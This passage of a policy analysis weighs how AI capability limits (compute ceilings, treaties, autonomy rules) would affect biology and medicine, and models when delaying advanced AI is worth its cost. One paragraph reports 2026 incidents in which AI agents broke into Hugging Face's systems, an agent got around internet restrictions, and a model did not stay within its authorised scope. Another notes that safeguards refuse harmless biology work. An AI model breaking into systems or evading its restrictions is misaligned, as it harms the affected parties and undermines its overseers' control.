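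The restrictions would also block large new biology models unless they were exempt. Little might be lost, because most biology models are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its available estimates of training compute range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and it concludes that a shortage of good data holds the field back more than limited computing power does.

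Some evidence suggests, however, that protein models benefit from larger training runs. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that the ESM protein models learn predictably more about structure and function as compute increases. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), which presents a small protein model, suggests that ESM2 performs better partly because its training run was larger, with about 7.5 times as much data. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably limit protein research somewhat, but much less than it would limit general AI.

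### How better methods raise a fixed ceiling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, a run at a fixed ceiling C will, after t years, produce a model as good as one that would have needed

C × 3^t

at the start. Researchers call this larger number effective compute. It grows tenfold when 3^t = 10, which takes log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. By then, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a model as good as one that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today.

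A comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 closely fits this rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 on most tests and used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventh of GPT-4's compute. At threefold progress a year, the expected reduction in compute over 21 months is a factor of 3^1.75, or 6.8.

Aguirre would let regulators lower the ceiling to offset better methods. To keep effective compute constant at this rate of progress, they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.1 years and to 10²⁴ after 6.3. The second cut would lower the limit to the treaty's level, which would cover biology models the size of Evo 2. Better methods would also let biologists train some of those models with less compute. *ProtModernBERT* reports that better data selection and training methods greatly reduced the compute needed compared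 with ProtBERT, an older protein model that took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban research that makes general models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. They want the ban because home computers might otherwise eventually be able to train dangerous models. If the ban worked perfectly, effective compute would never rise above the treaty's ceiling. If progress continued in secret at 30% a year, effective compute would still rise tenfold in about nine years.

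Such a ban would also hold back specialised systems, which borrow many of their methods from general research. Google researchers developed the transformer, a network design built around attention, to translate languages, and AlphaFold's designers later borrowed the idea. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, and their ban is meant to prevent such advances. Even permitted projects that trained above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list.

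### Limits on generality

Aguirre wants to make general systems less attractive to build by changing who pays for the harm they cause. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is narrow, meaning designed for a fixed and limited set of tasks, or that it is weak, passive, small or demonstrably safe.

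The MIRI treaty would permit and encourage research on particular applications, including diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks. It would also allow exemptions from the compute ceiling for medical technology and self-driving cars. The head of the treaty's technical body would decide which projects are safe, but the United States and China could each veto the decision. Either government could therefore block a rival country's drug model for commercial reasons.

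Under both proposals, companies could keep improving systems such as Transpara, which reads mammograms, or the networks that control fusion plasmas. The proposals would hold back work that nobody has built a specialised system for. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This suggests that general models are already part of ordinary research, though it does not show which kind of AI helped more.

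Specialised tools and language models help scientists in different ways. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large general-purpose biology models on specific tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be. Experts told NTI that scientists mostly use language models to summarise research and suggest better experimental questions. A specialised system could hardly replace language models for this, because the questions can come from anywhere in science.

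Regulators would find it hard to decide whether an exemption for medicine should cover models such as GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for biology and drug discovery. According to NTI, it connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and it outperformed OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a test of biological research. If the exemption covers such a model, a company could train a very general system under a medical label. If it doesn't, it excludes a model that drug companies want to use.

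Exemptions would also have to cover the models that other developers build on. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's biology survey adapt existing ones, including 58 that are based on ESM-2. A ban on one large base model could therefore prevent dozens of small ones, even though each would need very little compute.

### Hazards of specialised biology models

A system that does only one thing and takes no action of its own can still be dangerous. A model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its behaviour could help someone design a vaccine or cause an outbreak. Aguirre accepts this and suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

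The US government applied the same reasoning in a 2023 executive order. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if their training used more than 10²³ FLOP. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. Evo 2 and the largest version of ESM3 would both have exceeded the biological threshold, while AlphaFold 2 would not. The order only required reporting, so it did not stop any research, and the government has since rescinded it.

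*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the European Union should apply the AI Act's strictest oversight for general-purpose models to ESM3. It points out that a malicious user could easily copy and run the smallest version. That version probably took less than a hundredth as much compute to train as the largest, so a compute threshold is a poor way to find the models that are easiest to misuse.

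Few developers of specialised biology models take precautions. Epoch AI found safeguards in 95% of leading language models but in only 1.4% of other biological models. Epoch did not assess how well the safeguards work, and many of the models without them may not need any. Models that do need safeguards are often hard to protect, because anyone who can download a model can retrain it on data its developer left out.

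Evidence about the size of the danger is mixed and mostly concerns general models. NTI describes a randomised trial in which language models from mid-2025 gave beginners no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory work. Another study found that they helped substantially with biological tasks done on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Specialised models usually take more skill to use, but NTI reports that coding agents are making them more accessible. A rule that judged each system separately could miss the risk from a general agent that operates specialised tools.

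As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 and of the downloadable version of ESM3 left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. A model that has learned little about a family of viruses is also less useful for developing vaccines against them.

### Limits on autonomy

Aguirre's proposal also sets rules that become stricter as a system combines more capability, generality and autonomy. A developer whose system is strong in two of these would have to register it before training and pass independent safety audits before release. If the system is strong in all three, a government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training. The developer would also have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and build in an off switch that nobody can remove.

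These rules would barely affect many useful machines. A driverless car, for example, would face about the same regulation as today because it does only one kind of task. General assistants are more likely to be restricted. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks without much oversight. GPT-4 did not meet that description when he wrote, but today's leading models, which can also work as agents, probably would. They would then fall under the strictest rules, even in a clinic where a person checks every answer. To avoid that, a developer would have to build an assistant that is hard to turn into an agent, which Aguirre admits may be difficult.

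Automated research would lose the most. NTI describes a project in which OpenAI's general model GPT-5, working as an autonomous agent, designed and ran 36,000 experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks's robotic laboratories. If a rule required a scientist to approve every experiment, and each approval took one minute, the approvals would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Approving the experiments in batches of 384, at ten minutes per batch, would take about 16 hours. A limit on autonomy could therefore preserve most of the speed if people approved plans and budgets instead of individual steps.

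Even without capability restrictions, laboratories would limit what AI agents could do. According to NTI, automated laboratories can run particular procedures but still cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

Aguirre would also limit how fast a system may run, to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the full speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. If a model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token and writes 100 tokens a second, much faster than a person, each copy uses 4 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The limit would then allow 2.5 million copies to work together, which resembles the data centre full of experts that Amodei imagines. Aguirre's approval rules would be a much greater obstacle to such a data centre than his speed limit.

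The MIRI treaty treats autonomy differently, as it would let companies keep running existing models, including as agents. A laboratory that relies on today's agents might therefore lose less under the treaty than under Aguirre's rules, despite the treaty's far lower compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues thought this continued use acceptable because models in August 2025 did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that AI use would need tighter control if governments waited until models were more capable. Developers have since released much stronger models.

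### Limits on access

A company or government can also allow a powerful model but restrict who uses it. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only through what it calls trusted access, and the first partners include the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Restricting access this way would preserve most of the benefits that large companies can deliver. But a university group or a laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to get approval, and Epoch AI reports that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models.

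Refusals are a less visible restriction. People NTI interviewed said that safeguards in general-purpose models often interfere with harmless biology work. A virologist and a criminal may ask a similar question, and a model that cannot tell them apart has to refuse both or answer both. If companies can confirm a user's identity and employer, they can safely refuse fewer questions, but the user has to give up some privacy and wait for approval.

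Another option is to control the materials needed to act on a dangerous design. A US Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require companies that make custom DNA to screen the sequences ordered and verify their customers' identities. Many already do this voluntarily. NTI reports that critics object to the bill's reliance on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, because AI could design harmful sequences that don't resemble them.

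A made-up example shows how much screening might delay research. Suppose companies receive 100,000 DNA orders, 10 of them from people who intend harm, and the software flags 90% of those 10 and 1% of the rest. It catches 9 harmful orders and delays about 1,000 legitimate ones. If each review takes three days, legitimate researchers wait a combined 3,000 days. That delay matters, but it is spread over 1,000 projects, and everyone else can use both the AI and the DNA as before. Screening is likely to slow medicine much less than keeping the models themselves away from most biologists.

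### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that could find unknown security flaws in real software. NTI reports that the company withheld it from general release and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity partners. It was the first time a major developer had withheld a model since OpenAI briefly did so with GPT-2 in 2019. Within days, news outlets reported unauthorised access to the model.

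Mythos Preview was also good at biology. On a new test of biological data analysis, it solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts could not. Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its hacking ability, but this also denied biologists access. The developer of a specialised biology system could have released it without releasing a hacking tool. With a general model, a danger in one field can delay benefits in all the others.

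Several pauses followed later in the year. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in an incident in which agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had again paused training its most capable models, and had paused using them with tools, after an agent got around internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

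The evidence that people lost benefits from these decisions is weak so far. NTI's interviews suggest that safeguards frustrate researchers, but NTI does not estimate how much work the safeguards prevented. A training pause of a few weeks delays later models by perhaps as long. Even if one of those models would have found a good drug, the loss would appear only after years of trials and would be hard to trace to the pause.

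The losses from restricted access would be easier to measure. A developer that couldn't admit every laboratory on its waiting list could choose among them by lottery, then compare how many experiments the laboratories with and without access completed and how many of the results held up. Companies would learn how much a restriction was hindering research while it was still in force.

The events of 2026 also provide little evidence about the effects of a permanent limit on capabilities, because customers kept their existing models during the pauses and developers expected to resume. A ban lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, would change which systems companies build and whether investors fund them.

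### Effects on investment

General AI has helped pay for specialised AI. Google DeepMind's founders wanted to build general intelligence, and the company developed AlphaFold along the way. NTI reports that Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery start-up, and that OpenAI has partnerships with two biotechnology companies. If a capability ceiling made AI companies much less valuable, they would have less money for projects like these.

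Specialised systems also run on chips that improve largely because developers of general models buy so many. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of the same AI performance fell by about 30% a year. If that trend stopped for five years, computing would cost about six times as much as it otherwise would. The MIRI treaty could stop the trend because it bans designing better AI chips. Aguirre's proposal has no such ban, and he expects smaller models to need huge numbers of chips anyway.

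At first, a low ceiling on training compute might make computing cheaper for scientists, since companies could no longer use their chips for giant training runs. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes as much computation as training AlphaFold 2 about 33,000 times. But few of the 33,000 systems that could be trained instead would have a dataset like the Protein Data Bank to learn from. The spare computing power would be most useful in subjects such as weather forecasting, which already have large archives of data.

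Aguirre expects companies facing a ceiling to make smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised. He suggests that a developer might use half its permitted compute for general training and the other half for training on a narrow set of tasks. The resulting system could be superhuman at those tasks and close to human level elsewhere. His prediction is plausible because high running costs have already encouraged companies to build smaller models. But it depends on investors continuing to fund the work, and many are now betting on systems that the ceiling would rule out.

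In an opinion article for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, proposes redirecting computing power without imposing a ceiling. Leading developers would agree to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate, without naming its source, that they now use less than 40% to run models for users. If the estimate is right and the total stayed the same, users would get nearly twice as much computing power. The proposal doesn't require any of the increase to go to medicine, and a company could meet the target by generating more videos.

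Thayer also wants the US government to use AI to cure cancer before the president's term ends in January 2029. He thinks computation may now be the main bottleneck in biomedical research. A cure by then is very unlikely, because a cancer drug that entered clinical trials today would, at the average pace, finish them in the late 2030s.

Restrictions could also move researchers into other fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work that their treaty would ban. Some of them would probably turn to medicine, energy or farming. They would help most where a field has good data but too few engineers to build a specialised system, a bottleneck that Relins and Birks describe as common. They could do much less to speed up a drug that is still being tested in patients.

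## What waiting would cost

If advanced AI could cure most diseases, each year of delay would result in millions of preventable deaths. Restricting AI capabilities could still save more lives than it loses by making a global catastrophe less likely. For people alive today, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk that AI kills everyone from 10% to below about 7%. Counting future generations usually favours a longer delay, as long as it eventually ends.

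### The argument that delay kills

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Disease and ageing cause most of these deaths, so advanced AI could in principle prevent many of them.

People who worry about delay share Amodei's view that a shortage of talented researchers holds medicine back. If AI supplied hundreds of millions more, a cure that would otherwise come in 2200 might come within a few years. Some people who accept this argument still want slower development, because they think a catastrophe would be worse than delay.

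The 62 million figure is an upper limit on the number of lives that could be lost to a one-year delay. Some people die because existing treatments never reach them. Nearly 5 million children a year die before the age of five, mostly from conditions that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. If a cure needs eight years of trials, a five-year delay in AI doesn't affect people who die in the first eight years, because they would have missed the cure anyway. The lives lost to the delay are those of people who die in the five years after that.

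### A break-even example

A simple illustration shows how much safer a delay has to make AI. Suppose that 0.73% of people die each year, that only people alive now count, and that everyone still alive when advanced AI succeeds gains equally. If AI fails, it kills everyone. Let r₀ be the risk of failure if developers launch the AI now, and r₁ the risk if they wait T years. Waiting gives people a better chance of benefiting if

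(1 − 0.0073)^T × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

With a 10% risk, launching now gives each person a 90% chance of benefiting. After five years, 96.4% of people are still alive, so waiting is better if 0.964 × (1 − r₁) is more than 0.90, where r₁ is the risk at that point. The risk therefore has to fall below about 6.6%.

If limited AI prevented a fifth of deaths during the wait, 97.1% of people would survive it, and a risk below about 7.3% would be low enough. But a fifth of deaths is about 12 million a year, and researchers have not shown that any AI system saves lives on that scale.

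The table shows the level below which the risk must fall for other delays and starting risks.

| Risk if launched now | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | 9.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 46.2% |

A high starting risk makes waiting easier to justify. A five-year delay has to remove 3.4 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.9 points from a 50% risk, because at the higher risk the people who die during the wait had a smaller chance of benefiting. With a 10% risk, a delay of more than about 14 years does more harm than good even if it makes AI perfectly safe. If limited AI prevented a fifth of deaths, the limit would be about 18 years. The example slightly understates the harm from long delays, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they get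 older.

The example also assumes that the gains from AI are so large that ordinary life hardly counts in comparison. Suppose instead that people have 40 years left on average and successful AI adds another 40. A catastrophe would take away the first 40 years too, while people who die during a delay lose only the extra ones. The risk then has to fall only from 10% to 8.9% to justify five years of waiting.

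If AI has only a one-in-four chance of curing many diseases, the expected gain is 10 years of life per person, and a five-year delay is worthwhile even if AI gets no safer. Deaths during the delay reduce the average gain by about 0.3 years per person, but postponing a 10% risk of death by five years adds about 0.5. The argument against delay is therefore much weaker if advanced AI might bring only modest medical progress.

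### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

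(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable by this measure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Both figures compare launching immediately with never launching, so they do not show that a short delay is a mistake.

In his next model, people can wait while safety researchers reduce the risk. The table shows the delay that maximises life expectancy for several starting risks and rates of progress.

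| Fall in risk per year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

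These results depend heavily on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. But deaths are concentrated among old people, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a worldwide rate of 0.75% a year. His model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay by more than a factor of three.

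His formula shows how much this matters. It is best to launch when the remaining risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives 18.6% with his death rate and 6.0% with the real one. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less once the ageing of today's population is included. With a starting risk of 10%, it grows from nothing to almost five years. The same model can therefore support either a brief pause or a long one.

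Bostrom also tries other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, he finds no reason to wait. If people also value each extra year less as their lives get longer, the best delay becomes 1.1 years. This last assumption seems sensible, since few people would toss a coin to either live twice as long or die immediately.

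He suggests "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and pausing just before wide use. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the following year, which would cut a 20% risk to about 10% in 16 months. For moderate risks, the best pause is therefore usually between a few months and a little over a year. The suggestion is plausible, but the rates are his assumptions, and no developer has yet had such a system to study.

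The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little time to wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can expect to live through a delay of several decades. Bostrom argues that if governments give more weight to people who are worse off, they should usually prefer an earlier launch.

He also argues that if specialised AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing, fewer people would die during a delay, so society could reasonably wait longer. He estimates that if age-related decline were about to slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths so quickly, because new treatments still have to go through trials and reach patients around the world.

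### Whether people can reverse a delay

Aguirre replies in *Keep the Future Human* that if humanity rushes to build AGI and fails, it cannot undo the catastrophe. If it instead waits until it can build AGI safely, he argues, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

People who die during the wait can't recover their loss either. "Almost everyone" is fair for a five-year wait, during which about 4% of people alive now would die, though that is still around 300 million people. It isn't fair for a 50-year wait, because most of today's adults would die before it ended. Aguirre wants a guarantee of safety before anyone builds AGI but doesn't say how long that would take.

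His argument is strongest where waiting provides useful information. A developer can launch a system after a year if tests show it is safe, but may be unable to stop a dangerous system it has already launched. In Bostrom's model, a system's probability of failing each test equals its risk. A system with an 80% risk fails most tests, but one with a 20% risk passes four out of five, so a few tests cannot reliably distinguish it from one with a 10% risk. In his eight scenarios, tests like these raise the expected benefit by 0.06% to 3.6%. Better tests would be worth more if developers acted on the results.

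Delays can also be hard to end. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong:

- A temporary ban could become permanent, especially if an international agreement left nowhere for development to continue.
- Development could move to secret military projects or to countries that refuse to join.
- Chips and training methods could keep improving, so that AI advances very suddenly once the ban ends.
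- A pause that comes too early could make people less willing to accept one later, when it would be more useful.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is at most a few months ahead, so a pause of several years would need government involvement. He doesn't estimate the likelihood of the problems he thinks a restriction could cause. Those problems are good reasons to give a restriction a clear end date or a clear test for lifting it, but they don't show that delay would do more harm than good.

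### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) calculates the largest one-off risk of human extinction that society should accept in return for the benefits AI could bring. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

When γ is 2, the well-being a person gets from a year of life is

u = 7 − 1/c

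where c is consumption relative to today's American average, and being dead counts as 0. Jones chooses the 7 so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with common American estimates of about $250,000 and $40,000. Today's average person has a well-being of 6. Ten times the consumption raises it to 6.9, and unlimited consumption raises it only to 7.

Risking a loss of 6 to gain 1 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary economic growth would make people richer anyway, so the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth overnight is half that, or 7.1%. If AI instead raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the limit would be 4.9%.

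Longer lives raise the risk society could accept because they add more years at nearly full value. Jones considers AI that cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He discounts future well-being by 1% a year. The value of a steady stream of future years is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the two rates, so it rises from 1/0.02, or 50, to 1/0.015, or about 67. Society could accept a risk of up to 25% for that gain alone, because 75% of 67 is about 50. The table shows the limits when AI also makes people richer.

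| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Wealth itself is worth a large risk only when γ is close to 1. Jones finds that case unappealing, because at γ = 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. He adds that poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so they could reasonably accept more risk than rich people.

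For limited AI, this means medical progress matters much more than growth. If specialised systems and human researchers could deliver most of the extra years of life, advanced AI would mainly add wealth, and only a small risk would be worth taking for it. The case for accepting risk would be much stronger if only advanced AI could greatly extend life. However, the doubling of life expectancy is an assumption, and no AI system has yet been shown to extend human life.

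Jones acknowledges that his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. But many people consider the chance of extinction much worse, since extinction would also end families, cultures and everything people hoped to leave behind.

### Counting future generations

In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that advanced technology could eventually support an enormous number of happy lives across the universe, so every year of delay loses a great deal of potential well-being. He still concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety ahead of speed.

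Suppose humanity could flourish for another billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of it on average, or 10 million years. On this view, even a delay of several centuries is worthwhile if it makes survival slightly more likely.

Jones seems to reach the opposite result from *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives future generations more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. If AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% for γ = 2. The results differ mainly because Jones compares using AI with never using it, so every future generation has shorter lives without AI. Bostrom compares an earlier launch with a later one, and most future generations benefit either way. Concern for the future therefore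 supports a temporary delay, but it can count against a permanent ban.

Other dangers also limit how long it makes sense to wait. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation while people are making AI safer. Suppose such dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting helps until AI's risk is about 1%, which takes about 22 years. After that, another year of waiting reduces AI's risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the risk from the other dangers that year. Binder (2021) studied this kind of trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

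Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and critics think this makes its results misleading. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objects that people alive now want their children to be happy and the world to continue, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Another commenter argues that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent under present circumstances.

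Bostrom replies in the discussion that he would not endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complete one. A commenter defending him points out that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, and cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a simple, direct question did not consider extinction uniquely bad. In the same study, however, people did consider it uniquely bad when the question drew attention to its long-term consequences. Many people probably care about both their own survival and humanity's future, which would justify longer delays than Bostrom's paper recommends but much shorter ones than *Astronomical Waste* would allow.

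### If the catastrophic risk is small

All of these calculations depend on a risk that nobody can measure. Andrea Miotti has called for a treaty to ban superintelligence. In a reply published in the political magazine Persuasion, a writer who has worked with computers since the early days of programming argues that fears of extinction misrepresent the technology.

The author makes three main objections. Intelligence is a collection of abilities, so it makes little sense to speak of machines passing humans on a single scale. AI that writes software continues a long trend of programming languages moving closer to ordinary English, and nearly all improvement eventually levels off. The author also sees no reason why AI would develop its own goals, let alone decide to exterminate people.

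The first two objections are weak. An AI system could be dangerous by surpassing people at a few important tasks, such as hacking or designing viruses, whether or not anyone can measure its general intelligence. Improvement may well level off, but that could happen after AI has far surpassed human ability. The third objection is more serious, because nobody has shown that a capable system would try to kill people. But a system could do great harm while pursuing a goal people gave it.

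The author's best argument is that restrictions could block AI's protections along with its dangers. For example, they could keep scientists from using AI to develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even one that works against many viruses. AI might also help prevent an asteroid strike or the collapse of food supplies. If the danger is small and these benefits are large, restrictions would mostly be a loss. The size of that loss depends partly on whether specialised systems, which most proposals for limited AI would still allow, could provide the same protection.

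In the break-even example, a delay that completely removed a 1% risk would be worthwhile for people alive now only if it lasted less than about 16 months. For a 0.1% risk, the limit is about seven weeks. If the author is right, a long ban would then cause far more deaths than it prevented, unless future generations also count. But a few weeks of safety testing could still be worthwhile, and the Persuasion article calls for independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems.
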